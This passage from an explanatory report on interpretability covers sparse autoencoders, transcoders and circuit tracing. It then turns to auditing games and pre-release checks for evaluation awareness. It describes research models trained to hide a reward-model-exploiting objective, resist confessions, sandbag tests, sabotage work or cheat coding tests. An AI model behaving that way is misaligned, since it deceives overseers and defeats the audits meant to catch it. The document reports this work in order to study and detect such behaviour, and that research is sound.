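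Nobody seems to have published a larger readable model of this kind since, and Barez and colleagues still describe going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as challenging. A related approach may be more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) leave the weights dense but let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at once. They found circuits for 14 of 15 test sentences, with a median of 12 neurons. When they cut the number of active neurons from 64 to 8, they needed only about 2.3 times as many total neurons to keep the same loss. But their model has five layers and was trained only on children's stories, and they find circuits by zeroing everything else, so Drori's doubts apply to their circuits too.

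Special training may also be less necessary than it seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons give about as sparse a description of an ordinary language model's computation as features from sparse autoencoders do. If so, researchers could look for small circuits in the models people already use instead of training new ones.

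## Readable substitutes for the layers of existing language models

Researchers can study a language model already in use, without changing it, by training a second network to imitate some of its layers using features that are easier to label than neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They call a language model with these substitutes in place a *replacement model*, but most of their findings come from a version that can't run without the original model.

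### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few features. The scheme that stored two features, p and q, as the single number h = p − q is a tiny example. An *encoder* turns h into two feature activations, a₁ = ReLU(h) and a₂ = ReLU(−h), and a *decoder* rebuilds h as a₁ − a₂.

For a language model, the autoencoder has to rebuild a long list of activations, and its dictionary may hold millions of features. Nobody tells it what the features are. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

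loss = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The xⱼ are the model's activations and the x̂ⱼ are the reconstructed ones, so the first term measures the reconstruction error. The second term is a penalty, equal to the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a weight λ that the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use large numbers of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. If λ is too high, the autoencoder minimizes the total by leaving nearly every feature off and reconstructing the activations badly.

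The penalty also makes features activate more weakly than they should. Suppose h is 1, λ is 0.2 and the decoder is fixed. If a₁ is exactly 1, the loss is 0.2. If a₁ is 0.9, the loss is 0.01 for the squared error plus 0.18 for the penalty, or 0.19, so training pushes a₁ below its accurate value. Researchers call this *shrinkage*.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not what the next layer does with them. A *transcoder* uses the same kind of features to imitate an MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer). It takes the layer's input and is trained to produce the layer's output. If a layer receives h and returns 2p, a transcoder can keep the features a₁ and a₂ and give them decoder weights of 2 and 0, so a reader can see that the layer doubles p and ignores q.

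Ameisen and colleagues used *cross-layer* transcoders. Each feature reads the model's shared channels at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

loss = Σ (true output − imitated output)² + λ Σ tanh(c · w · a)

The first sum covers the outputs of every MLP layer. The second covers every feature, with a as the feature's activation, w as the overall size of its decoder weights and c as a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so tanh(0.1) is about 0.1, tanh(2) is about 0.96 and tanh(20) is almost exactly 1. Once a feature is clearly on, increasing its activation barely raises the penalty, so this term comes close to counting the active features and causes less shrinkage. Without w, training could lower the penalty without changing the output by halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoder weights.

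The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised error was about 11.5%. The researchers also trained a transcoder for Haiku with 30 million features. An average of 235 were active per token, and the normalised error was 21.7%. The method takes fairly little compute compared with training weight-sparse models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for a model with two billion parameters would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip.

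### One version that runs and one that explains a single prompt

To run the replacement model itself, the researchers overwrite each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's imitation, and later layers use the imitated values. This model can answer any prompt without the original MLP layers, but it keeps the original attention layers, which are as hard to read as before.

With the 10-million-feature transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers drew the prompts from ordinary text and kept only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement therefore got half of these prompts wrong, but agreement on all text would probably be higher, since many tokens are easy to predict. The 50% figure is for the 18-layer model, not for Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger error.

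Because of this gap, Ameisen and colleagues study a corrected version, the *local replacement model*. They run the original model on a prompt and record its attention patterns and the true output of every MLP layer. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true one, they add the difference as a fixed number. If an MLP output should be 10 and the transcoder gives 8, the correction is 2. These corrections are specific to the prompt, so the same output might need a correction of 5 on another prompt.

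| | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | Transcoder features | Transcoder features plus fixed corrections |
| Attention patterns | Calculated as usual | Copied from the original's run |
| Prompts it covers | Any | One |
| Can run without the original | Yes, apart from the attention layers | No |
| Agreement with the original | 50% on the harder tokens | Exact |

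The exact agreement is no evidence of understanding, because a transcoder that always returned zero would agree just as well after correction. The corrections would then contain the entire output of every layer. The important measure is how much of each layer's output the features reproduce without the corrections.

### How much a graph covers

Fixing the attention patterns makes the local model much easier to analyse because each feature's input becomes a sum of contributions, each equal to an earlier feature's activation times a weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to that feature's input. The researchers draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the possible answers and the corrections ("error nodes").

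The graph does not explain error nodes. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Features and words supplied 80% of the input to the graph's nodes, with nodes weighted by how much they mattered to the answer. Only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the two figures were 78% and 37%.

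These graphs are also too big to read, so an algorithm removes the least influential nodes. For a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show what this costs, counting the removed nodes as unexplained:

| Nodes kept | Share of node inputs explained |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default setting) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion study of Haiku, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves rather than scoring it on a fixed test. They add that even in these cases they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

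### From Dallas to Austin

In one successful example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand and found a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features. The "Texas" features, together with "capital" features, activated features for saying "Austin". The graph also contained a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

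The researchers then tested this account on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Haiku give answers that were not capitals.

In the most direct test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". So the model represents the state at some step, and changing that step changes the capital it gives. The test doesn't show how much Haiku normally relies on this step compared with the shortcut, because the researchers chose how strongly to change the features. They often had to set features well below zero to change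 an answer, which Ameisen and colleagues think means the features capture only part of the mechanism.

Other groups have studied the same prompt in open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the software for these models, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses it on Google's Gemma-2-2B with a public transcoder of about 2.5 million features. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found a very similar two-step circuit in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so the Dallas result doesn't seem to be limited to Anthropic's models.

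### A sum that comes out slightly wrong

Arithmetic is a stricter test because a good account of the mechanism should predict exact numbers. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses several paths at once. Some estimate the sum as about 92, and another works out from the 6 and 9 that the last digit is 5. Combining these results gives 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, which is consistent with 9 + 9 ending in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers were broadly right that there are separate paths for size and last digit, but their account was not precise enough to predict this result.

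### Prompts that the graphs don't explain

Many failures come from attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. Their graph shows that a feature for the text after "(b)" led to the answer "B". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened through the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining.

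Unusual prompts cause a different problem. When the researchers asked for password-stealing software in garbled spelling and mixed capitals, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what triggered the refusal. The transcoder had learned from more ordinary text and imitated the model badly here. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since attackers look for unusual prompts.

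Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In larger dictionaries, the features involved were even more specific. Researchers can group these features by hand for one prompt, but another prompt may need a different group.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

In the replacement model proper, each layer's imitation receives the mistakes of the layers before it. If each of 30 layers preserved 98% of what matters, and the losses were independent, the share left at the end would be

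0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

So about 55% would remain. To keep 90%, each layer would have to preserve about 99.65%. These figures are calculated, not measured on any model, and real errors may partly cancel or make one another worse.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change inside the original 18-layer model and its local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be identical. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. A larger dictionary imitated the layers more accurately, but the effects of changes matched slightly less well, so more features don't necessarily bring the replacement closer to the original's mechanism.

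The evidence is better for short paths. Across 20 prompts, the graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing features. This supports using the graphs to form hypotheses that researchers then test on the original model, including in audits, but it is far from enough to justify replacing the original.

### DeepMind's negative results

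In March 2025, the month Anthropic published circuit tracing, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that sparse autoencoders had failed a practical test. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). They trained some probes on the model's ordinary activations and others on a few sparse autoencoder features, then tested both on new kinds of jailbreak.

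The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, and the probes that used autoencoder features did worse. The team had expected the features to help, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn an accidental pattern, such as a phrase that happens to be common in the training jailbreaks. Partly because of these results, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment".

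Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They also tested whether the features might reveal things nobody had thought to look for, such as misleading correlations or poor-quality data. Sparse autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall being "initially tricked" by several apparent gains that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

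These results undermine the assumption that features with readable labels must be more useful than raw activations. They count against the dictionaries but not against white-box access, since the probes that did better also read the model's activations. They also don't test whether transcoders can trace a mechanism, which probes don't attempt.

DeepMind's team has since turned to more practical goals. A probe that catches harmful requests can be good enough for such goals even if researchers don't know how the model represents harm, but they would need to know that to build a transparent replacement.

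A later result suggests one reason for the poor performance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. This could happen if, for example, redness and roundness usually occur together. An autoencoder can then reduce its penalty for using many features by learning one "red and round" feature instead of two, and still rebuild most of the data well without finding either true feature.

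### Can anyone compress a model into an explanation?

Even with better dictionaries, a large model may have no explanation short enough for people to use. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, somebody could probably build a far smaller model that does the same. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

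Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that people can summarise a model, but they argue that a summary leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also think the field's record is poor. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They also cite DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders. They don't discuss circuit tracing, which was two months old when they wrote.

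The argument gives strong reason to doubt that a paragraph could completely explain a model, but it proves less about explanations of a model's methods. For example, "The model finds the state that contains the city, then that state's capital" could be true of a model that knows thousands of cities. The sentence is short because it leaves out the list of cities, and nobody could shrink the model to that length without losing the list. Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right to reply that an error might be in the omitted list.

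Another answer is that no person has to read the whole explanation. If AI systems can check an explanation as long as the model itself, people can ask about the part that concerns them. If only a millionth of a ten-terabyte model were relevant to whether it deceives people, that part would still be ten megabytes, or well over a million words of English text, so people would need help even with that. They would also need a way to find the relevant part and to know that they had found all of it.

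Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, takes up a similar objection in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He says that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is a good reason to expect progress, since researchers can repeat an experiment on a network exactly and change any number in it, though the resulting explanation may still be long.

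Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down. In *representation engineering*, which Hendrycks has helped develop, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott say this has made models more honest and harder to attack, even without a mechanistic explanation. This approach may not be very different from circuit tracing, since the "Texas" group that Lindsey and colleagues replaced was also a pattern spread over many components. The main difference is that researchers using circuit tracing try to find what produces the pattern and what it leads to.

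### Substitutes in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a replacement model that could stand in for a frontier language model. Much of the recent work tries to make attribution graphs easier to produce and read. A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder would need about 250 working years. *ADAG* automates the interpretation of graphs by grouping components that play similar roles and having a language model describe what activates each group and what the group contributes to. It scores each description by how well a simulator can use it to predict the group's measured behaviour, and the same method can score descriptions written by people. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* has a language model write four or five versions of a prompt, with the same structure but different subjects, to help work out what each feature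 responds to.

Some researchers, including Arora and colleagues, work with a model's own neurons instead of substitutes. This avoids the errors that substitutes make when imitating the MLP layers, but people still have to interpret neurons that may mix several meanings.

Another alternative is to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. The small network with the planted fault shows the idea:

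y = [b + ReLU(a − b)] + [10·ReLU(a − 99)]

For whole numbers below 100, the second part is always zero, so nothing in those numbers would train a transcoder to learn a feature for the fault. The parts of a weight decomposition must add up to the whole network, so they have to include the extra weights, and an auditor could then notice a part that no ordinary input uses. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that such methods had shown initial success in small-scale settings. Nobody seems to have used one to decompose a frontier model.

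## Blind audits of models with planted objectives

Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs leave out too much of a language model to replace it, but an auditor may only need to find one fault. Olah's team at OpenAI used an *auditing game* to test whether its tools were good enough for that. As *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes it, one researcher alters a neural network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and must use interpretability tools to work out exactly what changed, without looking at images the network misclassifies.

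Anyone with enough images might find the rifles by luck, but the team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably. Olah hoped that tools that could find a colleague's changes would also find alignment problems in real systems, at least while those systems weren't trying to deceive the tools.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a harder version of the game, using a language model they had trained to hide its objective from anyone who asked.

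### A model that exploits its grader

Chatbot developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes. If one scores long answers slightly too highly, the chatbot learns to pad its answers. A chatbot that knew about these mistakes could exploit them on purpose, even when doing so made its responses worse for users.

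*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues gave a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku this objective in two stages. They first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others would hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

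The other five serve as a test. A model that had only picked up 47 strange habits would be unlikely to show five more, but a model that had learned to seek high scores from reward models might act on any preference described in its training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and found that their version also exploited preferences it had not been trained to exploit. This happened when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when it was trained only to imitate high-scoring answers.

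One claim in the invented study is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a chatbot's behaviour, which gives the model a reason to keep quiet. In the replication, the researchers also had Claude devise ways to extract a confession, and trained the Llama model to resist them. Confessions then fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret or could write the beginning of the model's answer.

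### Questions, training data and internals

Three of the four human teams that investigated Anthropic's model found its objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate. Later experiments on the same model and its Llama copy are more informative about which kinds of evidence help an auditor.

Direct questions rarely work on a model trained to deflect them. Concealment training mostly covers what the model writes as the assistant, so an auditor can sometimes learn more by having it write something else. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of samples revealed something about the reward-model biases when their model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4% did when it continued a text about the assistant in the third person. At those rates, 20 samples would contain at least one revealing passage about 21% of the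 time with the first method and 91% with the second, though the auditor would still have to recognise it. Both methods failed almost completely on the Llama copy after its concealment training, so an auditor can't count on them.

Auditors can find the objective much faster by searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let AI agents search the documents from the first stage of training. The agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from the second stage did worse. They seemed to assume that the fault came from that stage, and did most of their searches there.

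It is harder to tell how much the model's internals contributed. The sparse autoencoder in the original interpretability audit was trained on the fictional documents. In later tests, AI agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on those documents but failed with one trained on data without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that such a tool may mainly be a complicated way to search for incriminating text. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents to include, and there may be no document that describes the fault.

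The Llama replication gives some reason for optimism. Sheshadri and colleagues used an autoencoder trained on ordinary chats with the unaltered model. They summed each feature's activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was also active when the model put a country's population in brackets, added pointless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. Because these habits have nothing obvious in common, an auditor who saw the same feature active during all of them would have good reason to suspect a common cause. The feature was also active on passages about the Oxford study.

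But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In the unaltered model, the feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and machine learning, so a blind auditor would not have learned much from its usual meaning. The researchers say they are unsure whether finding it would have helped a team win.

### Agents that play the game repeatedly

A person who has learned a model's planted objective can't audit that model blind again, so human teams can't show whether a particular tool improves the chance of finding the objective. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeatedly start an audit from the same state.

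The investigator agent could talk to Marks and colleagues' model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it found the planted objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to an early idea. Running many copies in parallel and having another agent combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If ten runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would find the objective about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to pick out the correct diagnosis from the wrong ones.

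Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The agent still had to find the reason for this habit and all the others.

Bricken and colleagues developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so its success rates may overstate how well it would do on other models. They also built an agent that writes tests for a behaviour somebody has specified. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third agent held hundreds of conversations looking for concerning behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many conversations it flagged.

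### Describing activations in words

An autoencoder feature comes without a label, so somebody has to work out what it means. Since at least 2024, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary language.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the activation oracle, which is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Researchers insert activations from the original model into the oracle's input, ask a question about them and get an answer in words. Auditing tests for these oracles include naming a secret word that a model gives hints about but never outputs, and detecting that fine-tuning has made a model misaligned.

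An oracle's correct answers can be misleading because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, the oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. For example, if the activation comes from a conversation in which a model agrees to hide a mistake, an oracle that recovers the words can identify the deception, but an auditor could have learned as much by reading the conversation. Fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

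Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that works without anyone having to ask it questions. Their *natural language autoencoder* consists of two copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, as in sparse autoencoders, but the activation is encoded in words instead of a short list of features. After training, the reconstructions had 60% to 80% less error than always guessing the average activation.

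This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could develop a code that people can't read. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers reduced this risk by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. They later found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstructions, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

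### From a chocolate omelette to the hidden objective

The researchers then gave an AI agent this tool and let it talk to the model with the hidden objective, but gave it no training data. In a typical successful run, the agent first gets the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe that doesn't need it. The agent then reads descriptions of the activations throughout the answer. Some of these descriptions include "known reward model biases" or a similar phrase as an explanation of the behaviour, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The agent can then connect the chocolate with the model's other habits and report that the model is exploiting mistakes it knows about.

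Earlier tools had trouble with the last step. An autoencoder trained on general text gave agents a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The written descriptions helped agents explain the odd habits they had already found, but didn't help them find many more.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without training data, agents with the new tool found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. This is the clearest evidence from the game that internals can supply something that questions and documents didn't. These results aren't directly comparable with the 13% that Bricken and colleagues reported, since the agents and their instructions were different.

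The researchers also had help that a real auditor might lack. Earlier work on the same model had located a reward-model-bias feature in a layer just before the middle, so they read activations from that layer. The output of a tool trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know in advance which layer to read.

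The two copies also started from the altered model's weights, so they had indirectly learned about the Oxford study. The first copy could therefore have recalled the study when given an activation about chocolate, even if the activation didn't contain it. This may not matter much to an auditor who wants the right diagnosis, but it would make the description unfaithful to the activation.

### False alarms

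The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. An auditor can catch mistakes about the text by rereading it, but cannot check a claim about the model's objective this way.

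The best figures on false alarms come from a different use of the tool, detecting when a model represents a conversation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 tokens at random from the model's side of each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations (4%), both of which were about designing tests. They flagged less than 1% of ordinary chats on Claude's website.

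These rates depend on how much an auditor reads. If the 4% came from independent errors, each description would have about a 0.08% chance of being wrongly flagged. An auditor who read 1,000 descriptions from innocent conversations would then have a more than 50% chance of seeing at least one false alarm.

Oracles that answer questions may be worse in this respect, because the question suggests an answer. When the same team fine-tuned its tool to answer questions, simple wording changes shifted scores by up to 10%. One version made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock.

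### Fourteen behaviours, planted four ways

Success with one hidden objective may depend more on that objective than on the tools. *AuditBench* therefore has 56 target models, some with subtle faults and others with obvious ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes only the given tests. They planted each behaviour in four ways. The model learned it either from 3,000 example conversations or from 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the model to conceal the behaviour, either by imitating evasive answers or with a method that also penalised confessions.

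The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each target and configuration.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
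| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods that depend on the helper model to write a varied set of prompts and collect the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same methods, it did no better than with chat alone.

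White-box tools helped with some targets. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and their concealment by imitation. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and the agent did slightly worse with them on models that had been penalised for confessing. Sparse autoencoders were of little use overall.

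The one clear exception was in one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and for criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. With activation oracles the agent found it in 14 of 16 runs, but with each of two black-box tools it did so in 15.

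The agent can miss a fault even when a tool points to it. In a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating. In other cases, tools distracted the agent. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these faults.

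So the low scores for white-box tools partly reflect this agent's limits, and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same features. The scoring was also generous, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every target also had a planted fault, whereas a real auditor has to recognise when there is nothing to find.

### Adding innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes auditing games in which the UK AI Security Institute included honest models. Two of the five models in the final game deliberately underperformed on tests, or *sandbagged*, and three were honest models with distracting habits. The auditors first classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. When they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly, whereas coin flips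 would average two and a half.

Reading the models' answers and trying different prompts failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well. Probes on the activations did better, and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but they also raised false alarms over harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best. This restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Sparse autoencoders and other probes showed some promise after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging.

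In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a much better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. A researcher correctly identified all five within two hours, using about 2,100 conversations that an automated agent had held with the models rather than the models' internals. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had noted sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. Auditors may not need to examine a model's internals if the model doesn't try to hide its faults.

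### How realistic is a planted fault?

Researchers who plant a hidden objective in a model know what an audit should find, so they can measure how often it succeeds. That rate determines how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and an audit catches 42% of these and never raises a false alarm. It clears 958 models, 58 of which have a hidden objective. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model has a hidden objective only from 10% to about 6%.

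This calculation applies to real models only if their faults are about as hard to find as planted ones, and they may be harder to find. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. An AI agent could identify the subject much more accurately by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning than by prompting the model. A fault that develops gradually in ordinary training might be spread much more widely, and the auditor might have no version of the model without the fault for comparison.

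In *AuditBench*, the agent's success varied widely with how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and by imitating evasive answers. For the same 14 behaviours, it succeeded only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and from penalties for confessing. An interpretability tool tested only on the first group would look much more useful than it was.

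Planted faults can also be too hard to find. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to sandbag, so the models never had to write out a plan that an auditor might have read. A model that came to sandbag by itself might leave such evidence, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch. In a post about the games, also titled *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the researchers add that their sandbaggers probably weren't different enough from honest models that hadn't shown their full ability.

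Nobody knows which way of planting a fault best resembles what future training will produce, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on faults planted in many different ways. Researchers will also need new auditing games, because a model whose training data describes a published game could name the hidden objective without investigating. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had no knowledge of Marks and colleagues' experiment.

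## Internal inspection of Claude models before release

When Anthropic's researchers inspect a Claude model before release, they have no planted fault to look for, so they can't score the inspection against a known answer. They have used the model's internals mainly to check their other safety tests. A model might pass these tests because it would behave well anywhere, or because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

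Anthropic publishes its test results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, includes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release.

### Signs of a test inside the model

During safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that the situation looked like a test, and did so more as training went on. Models that write this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Researchers could exclude those runs, but that works only if a model always mentions its suspicion. Anthropic therefore wanted to know whether unstated suspicion also affected behaviour.

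To find what had changed during training, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and used it to compare an early snapshot of the model with the final one. Some of their prompts were *honeypots*, invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. On these prompts, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased most in activity. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also became more active on some of the tests, while little changed on ordinary documents.

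For the honeypots, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the increase can't be a response to the model's own remarks about tests. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on very similar scenarios, which may partly explain why it treated them as suspicious.

A second method exaggerates the differences between two models' outputs. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every candidate a score, and the researchers changed these scores to

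amplified score = new score + α · (new score − old score)

If Sonnet 4.5 gives a word a score of 2 and the older Sonnet 4 gives it 1, then with α = 1 the amplified score is 3. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario that Sonnet 4.5 had not called a test. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 already had some tendency to make such remarks in cases where it didn't make them.

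### Suppressing the idea of a test

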